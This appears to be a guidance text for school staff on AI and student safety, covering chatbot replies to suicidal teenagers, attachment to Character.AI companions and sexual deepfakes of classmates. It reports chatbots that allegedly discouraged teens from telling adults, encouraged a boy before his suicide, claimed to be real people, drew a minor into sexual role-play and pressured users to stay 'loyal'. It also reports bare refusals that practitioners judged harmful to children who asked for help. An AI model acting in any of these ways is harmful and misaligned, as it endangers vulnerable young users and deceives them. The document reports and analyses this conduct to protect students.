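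Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) found that five AI therapy apps were often no safer than general chatbots. For the report, researchers and Stanford psychiatrists ran more than 3,100 exchanges with the apps, covering 13 conditions, including eating disorders. They rated one of the most popular apps an "unacceptable" risk.

A student may not think of a meal plan as a conversation about mental health, so a question about "talking to AI about your feelings" will miss it. Staff who are worried about a student's eating can ask whether an app has suggested what to eat or how to explain skipped meals. If the student is following such a plan, a school nurse or doctor needs to know what it contains, because the physical risk depends on how little the student is eating and for how long. Students with eating disorders can also be suicidal, so the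 questions below apply to them too.

### What the 2026 evaluations add

Most tests score a reply as safe if the chatbot refuses or gives a hotline number. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 social workers, therapists, psychologists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable children whether such replies would help. In interviews, they showed each practitioner two or three messages from an invented child, with two real chatbot replies to each. The 12 scenarios included abuse, bullying, isolation and eating disorders.

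Many practitioners thought a bare refusal could do harm, because a child who has always felt alone, finally asks for help and gets nothing may conclude that asking is pointless. They disliked long replies, because younger children stop reading after the first paragraph. They also disliked replies that listed steps before asking what was going on. Some replies sent a child to a parent who might be the problem. When a 14-year-old in one scenario wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, one reply only helped with the gift. Practitioners valued a short, kind reply that asked a question, named the danger plainly and directed the child to people who could help, starting with the most useful, such as a school counsellor.

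One practitioner thought that telling a child that school staff must report abuse, though accurate, would probably frighten the child into silence. This concern applies to staff as much as to software. Counsellors have to explain the limits of confidentiality, but this is a reason to explain at the same time what happens after a report and what the child can still decide.

The replies in that study date from the summer of 2025 at the latest, and each scenario was a single message, so it says more about what a good answer looks like than about today's chatbots. For those the evidence is thinner:

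- On open statements of suicidal intent, the newest models get nearly perfect scores on the existing tests, according to Zuromski and colleagues.
- On hints they remain weak. In one study in that review, chatbots answered indirect suicidal prompts inappropriately at least 20% of the time, and Egal and Taskin's test of half-told disclosures points the same way.
- On long conversations there are mostly the companies' own results. In OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company reports that safe replies to suicide and self-harm rose by 50% in long conversations, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over separate chats.

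It's hard to tell what the 50% means because OpenAI gives no starting point. It could describe a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. In October 2025 the company had reported that ChatGPT was over 95% reliable in long conversations, and a score that high can't rise by half. The May tests must have been harder, which suggests that the earlier figure overstated ChatGPT's reliability.

The update behind the May figures addresses a real weakness by having ChatGPT keep short notes on earlier signs of danger, for a limited time, and use them when a later request looks harmless on its own. Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, said ChatGPT had made "meaningful progress" in safety for teenagers but becomes less safe in extended conversations. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use it for emotional support.

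Zuromski and her co-authors point out that no study has followed young people to see whether talking to a chatbot about suicide leaves them safer or in more danger. They work for Crisis Text Line, where people answer texts from those in crisis, so they have a stake in how chatbots compare with human services. They still acknowledge that the evidence for human crisis services is limited too. These services reduce distress in the short term, but research hasn't established that they reduce suicidal behaviour.

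### Parental controls and alerts

ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to 988, the suicide and crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain, and elsewhere to a directory of helplines. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and said that sensitive conversations would go to models that reason for longer before replying. The controls, introduced that September, send parents safety notifications about their teenager's use, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same update promised adult users a "trusted contact", a person they choose whom ChatGPT could notify. An 18-year-old still at school would come under the adult arrangement.

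Parental alerts might have mattered a great deal in Adam's case, and they are the clearest improvement since his death, but they reach only families who have set up the controls. The Raines thought their son was using a study tool, and parents who think that have little reason to look for a safety setting. A teenager can also open another account. *Fake friend* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2025) reported that ChatGPT did not verify ages or record parental consent. The software also has to recognise the danger before it can send an alert, and it is worst at recognising teenagers' hints. In its February update, OpenAI calls families' response "encouraging" but doesn't say how many use the controls, how many alerts they get or how many of those are false alarms.

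Alerting a parent puts some students in danger, such as a student who is writing about a violent father. According to Zuromski and colleagues, researchers haven't adequately worked out how a chatbot should identify such homes. A counsellor can at least ask the student whether it is safe to contact a parent.

These alerts don't go to schools, unlike those from a school wellbeing chatbot or monitoring software. A school will more likely hear from a parent who received a notification the night before and doesn't know what to do with it. The counsellor should treat that call like any other report that a student may be suicidal and see the student the same day, even if the parent now thinks it was a misunderstanding. A school that gets no call can't conclude that its students are safe, because other companies have different arrangements or none. Saltz and Leibowicz found that each developer is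 working out its response largely alone, without shared standards for when to involve a person.

### What to add to a suicide risk assessment

In a suicide risk assessment, trained staff find out how far a student's suicidal thoughts have gone. The danger can range from wishing to be dead to thinking about suicide, having a plan, intending to carry it out, preparing and attempting, and a student can move in either direction within one conversation. Staff often use a structured set of questions, the best known being the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives different professionals the same terms for severity. Depending on the answers, they may call emergency services, involve parents, and write a safety plan with the student that covers warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to keep dangerous things out of reach.

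The purpose of the assessment is to decide how much help and supervision the student needs now, not to predict suicide. A low rating can be wrong by the next day. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of 100 people at high risk, three or four die by suicide over the next couple of years.

The usual steps in Zuromski's review don't include asking about chatbots. Nobody has tested such questions in a trial, but the case for adding them is strong because so many young people keep their chatbot conversations to themselves. Four questions are worth asking after those about immediate danger, but never instead of them.

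The first question is whether the student has told a chatbot about these thoughts. Past attempts are the strongest sign of future risk, and a student may have told ChatGPT of an attempt no adult knows about, as Adam allegedly did. The question should name products and sound routine: "Some students talk to ChatGPT or a character app about this. Have you?" If the student has, it helps to know when that started and whether it has become more frequent.

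Staff then need to know what the chatbot replied. If the replies included information about methods, the assessor should find out which methods the student is now considering and can access, and tell the parents what to remove or lock away. If the replies included a helpline, the assessor can ask whether the student contacted it, and if not, why not. A referral in the log doesn't lower the risk, and by OpenAI's count Adam received more than 100 of them.

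The assessor should also ask directly whether the chatbot discouraged the student from telling anyone. "Did it ever say it might be better not to tell your parents, or us?" is easier to answer than a general question about secrecy. If the student says yes, that explains a long silence without blaming them. The question also brings out what the student expects to happen when adults find out, which the counsellor can discuss with them before calling home.

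Finally, the assessor should ask whether the student will show them the conversation. Students who play down their feelings in an office may have written openly to the chatbot at night, and the dates show whether things are getting worse. The student can keep hold of the phone and scroll to the relevant part. Seizing it, or reading months of messages about other things, would teach the student not to disclose again. Staff should not take a refusal or a mild chat as a sign of safety, since the student may have another account, use another app or have deleted a thread. They should protect the student without waiting to see the log. If the student shares the conversation, the assessor should note anything relevant to the student's risk and avoid copying the chatbot's replies about methods into emails or files that others will open.

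The answers can also change the safety plan. Several of the messages in the Raine complaint are timestamped between one and five in the morning, when a chatbot still replies but a counsellor is asleep. If the plan is only to stop using the chatbot, it provides no support at those hours, and the student may regard the chatbot as the only thing that has helped. It is better to agree who the student will wake or call at that time, and to save the number of a crisis line staffed by people in the student's phone before the student leaves the room.

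## Attachment to an AI companion

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of talking to characters on Character.AI. Most of the characters came from the television series *Game of Thrones*. Unlike Adam Raine, who had started with homework help, Sewell chose a product made for talking to invented people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Her complaint is the fullest public account of those months, but it gives only her side.

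### What family, school and therapist noticed

According to the complaint, Sewell began using the app in April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. By May or June he had become withdrawn and was spending more and more time alone in his bedroom. He quit the school's junior basketball team. By August he had lost interest in his classes and was often tired. The school cited him six times for being late because he couldn't wake up in the morning, and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late that year he began paying $9.99 a month for the app's premium version, using a card meant for snacks at school.

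His behaviour at home changed too. Garcia (2025) told the Senate that Sewell had been obedient and easy to parent. The complaint says that once he was using the app, he would sneak his phone back after his parents took it or look for an old device they had forgotten. He once borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and used it to open a new account.

Sewell's parents found him a tutor and a therapist, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The therapist saw him five times in November and December 2023, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and advised less time on social media. The complaint says the therapist didn't know that Sewell used Character.AI, and that his parents thought such products were a kind of game. His mother learned about his relationship with a character called Daenerys, or "Dany", only after he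 died.

The complaint doesn't mention any adult asking Sewell which app was keeping him awake, though someone may have asked, since a lawsuit against a company has little reason to record it. The usual question about social media would probably not have revealed a companion app, because there are no other people on it. The school had seen the lateness, the sleeping in class and the loss of interest, and according to the complaint, it responded with discipline.

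On 23 February 2024 Sewell talked back to a teacher and said he wanted to be thrown out of school. His parents took his phone until the end of the school year. His mother thought he was coping, since he watched television and spent time in his room as usual. But he wrote in his journal that he was hurting because he couldn't stop thinking about Dany, the chatbot character, and he tried to reach the app on his mother's Kindle and her work computer. On 28 February he found the phone and told the character he was coming home, a message that could be mistaken for part of a story by someone who hadn't read the journal. The chatbot encouraged him, and he died that evening.

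The complaint blames the app for the whole decline. The timing is consistent with this, because Sewell withdrew soon after he signed up, but he could also have been becoming depressed already when he found the app. The complaint also says that users can apparently rewrite a character's replies, and that an "edited" label appears under some messages in Sewell's account. Staff who read a saved chat from such an app should remember that the student may have written some of the character's lines.

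### How the lawsuit ended

Character.AI's company argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the lawsuit. The free-speech organisation FIRE reports in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE calls her analysis cursory.

In January 2026 the company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) explains that Google was involved because it had rehired the founders and licensed some of the technology in a $2.7 billion deal. The filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed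 Garcia's case and gave the two sides 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case never went to trial, so no court has decided whether the chatbots contributed to Sewell's death.

### Teenagers' own accounts of overreliance

Other teenagers have described similar attachments on Reddit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) studied posts from the site's Character.AI community, which has over 2.5 million members. The researchers searched posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit". They used an AI model to pick out posts whose writers seemed to be 13 to 17, then checked its choices by hand. This left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

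One researcher then coded the posts using six signs from research on behavioural addiction. Conflict means the activity clashes with the rest of the person's life or with their own wishes. Salience means it dominates their thoughts. The other four are withdrawal, relapse, tolerance (needing more over time) and mood modification (using the activity to feel better).

| Sign | What the teenagers described | Posts, out of 318 |
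|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at not being able to stop | 60 |
| Conflict | Putting the app ahead of everything else | 40 |
| Salience | Strong attachment to a character | 43 |
| Salience | Neglected or damaged relationships | 24 |
| Withdrawal | Distress when the company changed or restricted the app | 22 |
| Relapse | Quitting, then returning | 15 |
| Tolerance | Casual use that grew into something serious | 13 |
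| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better | 13 |

The researchers searched for posts about addiction and quitting, so these counts reflect the concerns of teenagers who were already worried and don't show how common dependence is among teenage users. Even for these teenagers the counts are probably too low, since a post about failing grades may not mention earlier attempts to quit. The researchers also had to rely on the ages the writers gave.

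Only ten posts mentioned concern from family or friends. Some writers may have left this out, but others said they hid their use because they expected people to judge them. Such secrecy would help explain why a student can be badly attached without any adult knowing.

### How attachment can develop

Attachment often starts with loneliness or distress. In the Reddit posts, 39 teenagers said they used Character.AI to cope with stress or escape their problems, 24 mentioned loneliness and 13 wanted support with their mental health. Ten wanted a creative outlet and eight were bored. One teenager began after a break-up, and several made characters to stand in for a missing or unkind parent. Sewell listed "not being lonely" in his journal among the things he was grateful for.

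The teenager then tells the character something private. The chatbot's next reply draws on it, so the character seems to understand them. Some of the Reddit posters said they could tell a character things they could never say to anyone they knew. Shame about the chats can strengthen the habit, because the chats become one more secret that the teenager shares only with the character.

The character also always replies, even when friends are asleep or tired of hearing about the same problem. The complaint says that Character.AI showed the three dots that usually mean a person is typing, and that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. After enough of these conversations, other people can seem slow and difficult. One Reddit poster came to prefer talking to chatbots and felt empty when trying to quit.

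Conversations can also become romantic or sexual. A language model continues whatever scene it is given, so flirtation tends to escalate unless a filter or the user stops it. The complaint alleges that several characters, one of them posing as a teacher, engaged Sewell in sexual role-play even though he had mentioned his age in chats. An adult in a 2026 Australian study said characters sometimes became sexual uninvited. Role-play can make a teenager with little experience of romance feel wanted, and give them a much stronger reason to hide the conversations from their parents.

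Once someone is attached to an AI companion, leaving it can feel like hurting a person. One character urged Sewell to stay "loyal" and avoid "other women", according to Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented his parents. Sewell wrote in his journal that he and Dany both became depressed when they were apart. A Reddit poster described a character as terrified before an update that might delete it, and another poster felt guilty for abandoning characters after deleting the app. A model playing a lover will write what lovers say when they part, so these replies can appear even if nobody at the company planned them. But a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to remove them, and Garcia's complaint alleges that this design was deliberate.

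Many teenagers don't go through all these stages, and some who do later cut back or stop. In 18 of the Reddit posts, use fell when the teenager made friends, started a relationship or became busy with other things. One teenager stopped role-playing after finding a boyfriend. In 40 posts, the writer realised that the app was doing harm, in one case after spending a whole summer talking to it.

### The case for companions

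The same posts also describe benefits. One teenager, who had left school at 15 and seen many therapists without finding a reason to keep going, wrote that this changed after discovering Character.AI. Others made fan art or wrote stories inspired by their role-play. In a study by Yu and colleagues, parents and developmental experts who read real chats thought that age-appropriate conversations could help young people practise relationships and learn about boundaries. The experts cautioned that text chats lack the facial expressions and tone of voice that teenagers need to learn to read.

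*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's moods change when they use an AI companion and then stop. The researchers built a Character.AI-style service and recruited 102 adults in Australia who had used companions before. Participants chatted with a character for about ten minutes a day for a week, then stopped for a week. They rated their mood three times a day during the first week and answered a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two. The researchers grouped them by their depression, loneliness and social anxiety at the start.

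Mood tended to rise during each day's session in all four groups, though the rise in the most socially anxious group could have been due to chance. Depression scores also fell over the week in the two groups with the widest range of problems, which had 33 people between them. Characters who acted as mentors or supportive friends improved mood in every group. Some of the 16 adults interviewed separately said the benefits had lasted, and one had learned over several months to organise their thoughts and calm down.

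The falling depression scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, and people who score high on such a questionnaire often score lower a week later whatever they do. The evidence for the researchers' main warning is also weak. They report that depression returned in one group of ten people after the chats stopped, and call the rise statistically significant. But the test value they print, 1.05, corresponds to a probability of about 0.29, not the 0.04 printed beside it, which means a change that large would occur by chance nearly three times in ten.

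Among the most distressed participants, mood was lowest with romantic characters and fell slightly during those chats. But people who already feel worst may choose romantic characters, so the characters may not have caused the low mood. The study also provides little evidence about sexual role-play, because the characters refused explicit requests and the researchers' software flagged only 23 of 17,305 exchanges as sexual.

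The comfort a student gets from an AI companion is probably real, and a counsellor who dismisses it will lose the student's trust. But the evidence comes from adults who chatted for ten minutes a day for a week, and the researchers excluded people with serious mental health conditions. A 14-year-old who talks to a character for hours every night may also feel better after each conversation, and that relief is part of what makes it hard to stop.

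### Ordinary play and emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that is hard to stop and displaces other people or activities. Ordinary play can look similar for a while, since teenagers have always become absorbed in novels, games and bands, and many have cried over a character's death.

| What to ask about | Ordinary play | Emotional dependence |
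|---|---|---|
| Control | Binges now and then, but stops when something else comes up | Tries to stop and can't, or finds ways around every limit |
| Other people | Shares the story with friends, or fits it around them | Skips lunch, classes or friendships to keep chatting |
| Losing access | Is annoyed or sad for a few days | Panics, can't sleep or grieves for weeks |
| Belief | Talks about the character as part of a story | Thinks the character loves them, waits for them or suffers without them |

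Loss of control is probably the most useful of the four, because it doesn't depend on how many hours an adult considers too many. Sewell's creation of a new account and his searches for old devices fit it, as do the Reddit posts about deleting and reinstalling the app. Displacement matters just as much but is harder to interpret. A student who eats alone with a phone may have dropped friends for a character, or may already have had nobody to eat with. Asking what lunchtimes were like before the app helps to tell these cases apart.

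A student's distress at losing access to an AI companion is easy to miss if nobody checks for it, but confiscating the phone to check is dangerous. A counsellor can instead ask what happened the last time the app was down or the student went on a trip without a signal.

Belief that the character is real is the least reliable sign, because teenagers can become attached to a program they know has no feelings. One Reddit poster felt anxious when away from a character, then felt bad while chatting with it because it was fake. So a student who says "I know it's just an AI" may still be dependent. It is more worrying if a student says the character is real, particularly if they also think it wants them to join it somewhere.

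Dark or violent content is a poor guide to dependence. In the Australian study, the software flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthiest group, mostly for violence or harassment in role-play, compared with 6% to 12% in the other groups. A gruesome battle scene on a student's screen is more likely to be fun than a sign of dependence. Sexual role-play needs attention even when a teenager isn't dependent, because the product shouldn't generate it for a child. The parents and experts in Yu and colleagues' study also considered the character's age and whether the teenager or the AI was leading the scene. Staff can ask about both without reading the whole chat.

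### Four services in Australia

In October 2025, Australia's regulator, eSafety, sent notices to four AI companion services, covering the previous three months. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, reports that none had robust age checks and that they relied on app-store ratings or users' own statements about their age. About 2% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used a companion app intended for adults.

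| Service | Australian children who had ever used it | Safety staff, September 2025 | Directed users to help when they mentioned self-harm | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | 37 | Yes | Added age checks and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | 1% | 6.5 | No | Ended free chat |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | None | No | Blocked Australian users |
| Nomi | 0.3% | None | No | Promised further age checks |

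Character.AI did best, but only 16 of its 37 safety staff were moderators. The service had over 28 million monthly users worldwide in mid-2024, according to Deng and colleagues, so each moderator would have had about 1.75 million users. In the three months the regulator examined, the company confirmed 3,164 user reports of pornography and 642 about self-harm.

eSafety welcomed the changes that followed its notices. Some of them are weaker than they sound. Chai now requires a subscription, but a subscription doesn't check anyone's age, and Sewell allegedly paid for one with his snack money. Chub AI's withdrawal can't have been a response to the formal notice, because the regulator's own findings date the block to 1 October, 15 days before the notice. Until then, the service had met Australians searching for some restricted characters with a message suggesting that they use a VPN, a tool that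 hides a user's location.

Most of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026, and they require online services to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. These rules are firmer than the companies' own age limits, which have changed over time. Character.AI originally accepted users from 13, or 16 in the European Union, while Nomi and Replika officially required users to be 18. According to Garcia's complaint, Apple's app store rated Character.AI 12+ until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+.

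### When a companion disappears

Character.AI began enforcing its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Chat ended for Australian under-18s in early 2026. Nolan reports that lawyers for families suing the company told Fortune they worried about how it would enforce the ban and how suddenly losing access would affect young people who had become dependent on its chatbots.

Nobody has published figures on where these users went. They may have moved to another companion app, asked an AI assistant to play the same character, passed the age check as an adult, or stopped using companions. The Australian regulator's survey found that some children were still using companions in early 2026, after the ban, but it didn't track individual children between products.

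The Reddit posts, which all predate the ban, show how teenagers reacted to smaller changes. Six mentioned trying similar services, and some said the new characters weren't the ones they missed. Seventeen said they had left or lost interest because filters had made the conversations dull, so stricter rules push some teenagers away. Others grieved, including one who asked whether it was healthy to cry over a character that had gone down and another who couldn't sleep for fear that a character would be gone by morning. Filters don't replace whatever the teenager was getting from the character, which may be why the experts in Yu and colleagues' study preferred "soft stops" to abrupt refusals.

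More users may soon lose their characters. The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to look for a buyer under court supervision. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), its notice to users, says that the service will keep running for now but wind down if no suitable bid appears. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) lists lawsuits from families among the company's difficulties. A closure would affect adult users, including 18-year-olds who are still at school.

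A sale could have the opposite effect. Two days after the filing, 40 American attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They also want protection for the private conversations the company holds, including some in which children discuss their mental health. Students who confided in a character may reasonably ask who will own their messages.

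When a student loses an AI companion through a ban, a shutdown or a confiscated phone, staff can treat the loss much like a break-up. They can ask what the student misses and who else could provide some of it, and check for suicidal thoughts over the following days. Sewell died five days after his parents took his phone. One case can't show that losing access caused his death, but he was writing about his distress in a journal while he seemed calm to his mother. If a parent plans to remove an app that a student depends on, it is safer to agree first on a time and on who will be with the student that evening.

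## Sexual fake images of classmates

AI can also harm students who have never used it. Students in several countries have used AI to turn ordinary photos of classmates into sexual deepfakes, which are fake nude or sexual images of real people. The student shown may first hear about the image through jokes, and the first adult she tells may be unable to find it.

### One day at a Louisiana middle school

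At about seven in the morning on 26 August 2025, a 13-year-old girl and two friends went to the guidance counsellor at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reconstructed the day for the Associated Press from a school disciplinary hearing, a police report and interviews. The girls had heard from boys at school that fake nudes were going round on Snapchat, an app that deletes messages seconds after someone views them. The 13-year-old had come to support the others and didn't yet know there were pictures of her too.

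The girls hadn't seen the images. They named a classmate and two students from other schools. The principal, Danielle Coriell, said the investigation made no progress that day because no student took responsibility. A sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing. Joseph Daniels, the 13-year-old's father, says a conversation with the counsellor that morning led him to believe it was "just hearsay and rumors". More girls came forward as the day went on. In the afternoon his daughter returned to the counsellor and asked to call him, and she says staff refused. She texted her sister, "It's not getting handled."

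Coriell checked again at two o'clock and still found no pictures. Fifteen minutes later the girl got on the school bus and saw the boy showing the images to a friend. A photo taken on the bus supports her account, and the superintendent, Jarod Martin, later said that bus video showed at least half a dozen students circulating the images. The girl slapped the boy and hit him again. Two classmates joined in, and then she punched and stomped on him.

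The district expelled her for 89 school days and sent her to an alternative school. On the day of her hearing, three weeks after the fight, the sheriff's department charged one boy with 10 counts of spreading images created with AI. It brought the same charges against a second boy in December and did not charge the girl. Investigators had found fake nudes of eight middle-school girls and two adults. They were looking into the fight at the time, according to the official statement quoted in CBS News' *Louisiana dad speaks out after students allegedly shared "extremely explicit" deepfake*, so adults found the evidence only after the girl had hit someone.

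The district disputes that the school failed to respond. In a statement with the sheriff, it said that staff began investigating immediately, interviewed several students and contacted parents. Martin called the public account "one-sided", and the district says privacy law prevents it from discussing the boys' discipline. The family's lawyer told CBS News that the accused boy changed schools without being suspended or expelled. In November the school board let the girl return on probation, which kept her out of sports and dances until late January. KPEL reported that the expulsion stayed on her record and that her family planned a federal lawsuit.

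By the district's account, staff did act, but they seem to have waited for a picture before protecting anyone. At the hearing, the girl's lawyer asked why the accused boy had been allowed on the same bus, and Coriell replied, "Kids lie a lot." Some children do lie, and a principal shouldn't suspend a student on a rumour. But moving the accused boy to a different bus for one afternoon would have needed much less proof than a suspension, and it would probably have prevented the fight.

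### Why staff can't find the picture

A "nudify" app is an image generator built to undress people in photos. The user uploads a picture of someone in clothes, and the program keeps the face and fills in a guess at the naked body, based on the huge number of images it was trained on. The result can be convincing. Daniels said of the pictures of his daughter that "you cannot tell the difference". The apps need only one photo and a few seconds, according to eSafety, the Australian regulator. Craig Webre, the sheriff in the Louisiana case, told Education Week that people can now alter images with little or no training.

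The original photo can come from almost anywhere. Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) reports that two North Carolina mothers say classmates used a softball picture of their daughters, aged 13 and 14. Lessons that tell students never to send a nude therefore don't protect them from this. Schools can reduce the risk a little by publishing fewer close-up, named photos of students, but eSafety acknowledges that some risk will remain because other photos are public.

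Disappearing messages make it hard for staff to confirm a report. By the time an adult starts looking, the image may exist only on the phone of whoever made it, or as a screenshot. Searching public accounts won't find images shared in private chats. Students who saw the picture may not admit it, especially if they passed it on, and the victim often can't show it to staff because nobody sent it to her.

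Finding nothing in a search is therefore only weak evidence that the images don't exist. Suppose a counsellor has heard from several girls and thinks there is a 70% chance that the images exist. If a search of public accounts would find a real Snapchat image one time in ten, finding nothing should lower the 70% only to about 68%. A similar report from another girl should usually raise the estimate by more than the failed search lowered it. She may be repeating the same rumour, so it helps to ask each student separately what they saw themselves, who told them and when.

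### How common it is

CDT, the American nonprofit behind the survey on AI romances, also asked students, teachers and parents whether they had heard of anyone sharing a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in the past school year. Laird and colleagues compare the answers with those that CDT (2024) collected a year earlier.

| Had heard of one | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Students in grades 9 to 12 | 15% | 12% |
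| Teachers | 11% | 8% |
| Parents | 7% | 10% |

The margin of error on the latest student figure is about two points either way, so the fall among students may be partly due to chance. The figures also don't measure how many students appear in such images, because hundreds of people can hear about one picture.

Thorn, an American child safety nonprofit, asks young people about their own experiences. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that in Thorn's late-2025 survey, 4% of those aged 13 to 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. CBS News had quoted an earlier Thorn figure of 1 in 17, or about 6%. In a high school of 1,000 students, 4% would be 40 victims, which is hard to reconcile with only 12% of students having heard of a case at their school. Strangers may have made some of the images, and some may predate the school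 year CDT asked about. Some victims may have kept quiet, and some answers may be jokes. The 4% is also a small share in a survey that is only moderately large, so it shouldn't be used to predict the number of victims in a particular school.

In England, 23% of secondary teachers knew of a pupil at their school who had created a sexual image or video of another pupil with AI, and 19% said the image had reached other classmates. Among primary teachers, 3% knew of such a case. These figures come from the polling service Teacher Tapp and were published in Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* in August 2026. The gap between the English 23% and the American 8% doesn't show that English schools have a worse problem, because the English figure is later and doesn't seem to be limited to one school year. Of the secondary teachers, 12% said pupils had made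 such images of a member of staff.

In June 2025 Australia's eSafety said that reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images had more than doubled in 18 months, compared with the total for the previous seven years. Four in five involved the targeting of females. An eSafety advisory from July 2026 says such reports doubled again last year. Neither publication gives the underlying counts, and publicity about the reporting service would raise the number of reports even if students made no more images.

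Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, said in September 2025 that this abuse was "erupting across Australian schools almost weekly". Once a week would be about 50 cases a year in a country with more than 9,000 schools. Judging by the English teachers' answers, that is probably a small fraction of the actual number. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant has said that schools don't always report these incidents to the authorities.

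### How prepared schools are

In the CDT survey by Laird and colleagues, 69% of American teachers said their school or district had not given them a policy on sexual deepfakes, and 21% said it had. Only 10% had learned in training whom to tell about such an image. Among students, 11% said their school had told them whom to tell, and 15% had heard how it would punish someone for sharing such an image. In Louisiana, the district's AI guidance dealt mainly with schoolwork, and its cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018.

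The share of teachers who said their school had given victims any help with reporting or removing images rose to 27%. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at CDT, told Education Week that students need to hear both what the punishment is and "who you report something like this to."

Figures on punishment are much less reliable. Of the teachers who knew of a student sharing a sexual deepfake, 59% said the school had expelled the student, suspended them for at least three days, or gone to the police. K-12 Dive reported 71% the year before. Schools may have become less severe, but only 37 teachers answered the later question, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 43% to 75%.

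### Signs that a student is a victim

In Louisiana the clearest sign was that the girl asked for help twice. Other students also mocked her, and she told the hearing she had spent the day "getting made fun of about my body". Teachers have reason to ask what is going on if they hear sudden remarks about one girl's body, or see a group huddled round a phone and hiding it when an adult approaches.

Later signs look like those of many other problems. After her expulsion the girl skipped meals, couldn't concentrate and did none of her online schoolwork for several days. Her father, who found her a therapist for depression and anxiety, says nobody noticed at first that she had stopped doing the work. Victims may feel shame, blame themselves or expect adults not to believe them, according to eSafety's *Guide to responding to image-based abuse involving AI deepfakes* (2026). A student who feels that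 way may avoid the bus, a class or a team without saying why.

An outburst can also be a sign. Sergio Alexander, a researcher at Texas Christian University, told the Associated Press that when adults ignore digital harm, "the only moment that becomes visible is when the victim finally breaks". When students with no earlier quarrel fight, staff should ask what happened that day before deciding on a punishment.

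### Asking a chatbot what to do

Some young people ask AI for advice about these experiences. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of those who had had an online sexual interaction, one in five told nobody about it, and 15% asked an AI tool for advice afterwards, compared with 7% of those who had experienced bullying or discomfort online.

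The 15% probably represents about 40 people, since roughly a quarter of the sample had had such an interaction. Thorn's category also includes requests for nudes and sexual messages, some of them welcome, and the figure doesn't separate out victims of deepfakes. Still, it shows that a chatbot may have advised a student before she sees the counsellor. The counsellor can ask what it suggested, because a student who has already deleted messages or confronted the boy may have been following its advice. The school can also make practical changes that a chatbot can't, such as moving someone to a different bus.

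### What to do, in order

**Believing and protecting the student**

Staff can treat a report as true to keep the student safe while others establish the facts. They can tell her that it isn't her fault, let her contact a parent if home is safe, and, that same day, separate her from the students she has named. It is better to move the accused student than the victim, who may feel punished if she is moved. eSafety also advises involving the victim in decisions.

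**Staff shouldn't view, copy or forward the image, even if it is fake.** In England, the UK Council for Internet Safety's *Sharing nudes and semi-nudes* (2024) tells frontline staff never to view, save or share such an image, and never to ask a child to send or download it. They also shouldn't delete it or ask the student to, because police may need it. Only the designated safeguarding lead may view it, and only in exceptional circumstances. If a student shows the image to a staff member before anyone can stop them, the staff member should tell the lead.

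Staff can still preserve evidence. In Australia, eSafety tells schools to write a description of the image and note where it is. Staff can also record account names, links, dates and captions. Thorn advises parents to save images as well as messages where possible, which conflicts with the Australian and English advice. It is safer for a parent to leave the phone as it is and ask the police what to do with it.

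**Counsellors should tell the person responsible.** In England this is the safeguarding lead, who also decides how to inform parents. Australian staff tell the principal, who appoints a senior member of staff to run the response. American schools have no single equivalent, but districts that take federal money must have a Title IX coordinator, who handles sex discrimination and harassment. An American counsellor should tell both the coordinator and the principal. Nobody else on the staff needs the details.

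**Schools should report the incident to the police first, then to any regulator.** The Australian guide puts police first because they can seize devices and interview people, which school staff mostly can't. The school then gives the police event number to eSafety if someone has shared the image or threatened to. A school without the picture can still report what several students have described. If a first search finds nothing, staff should ask what else the police can do and keep the protective arrangements in place.

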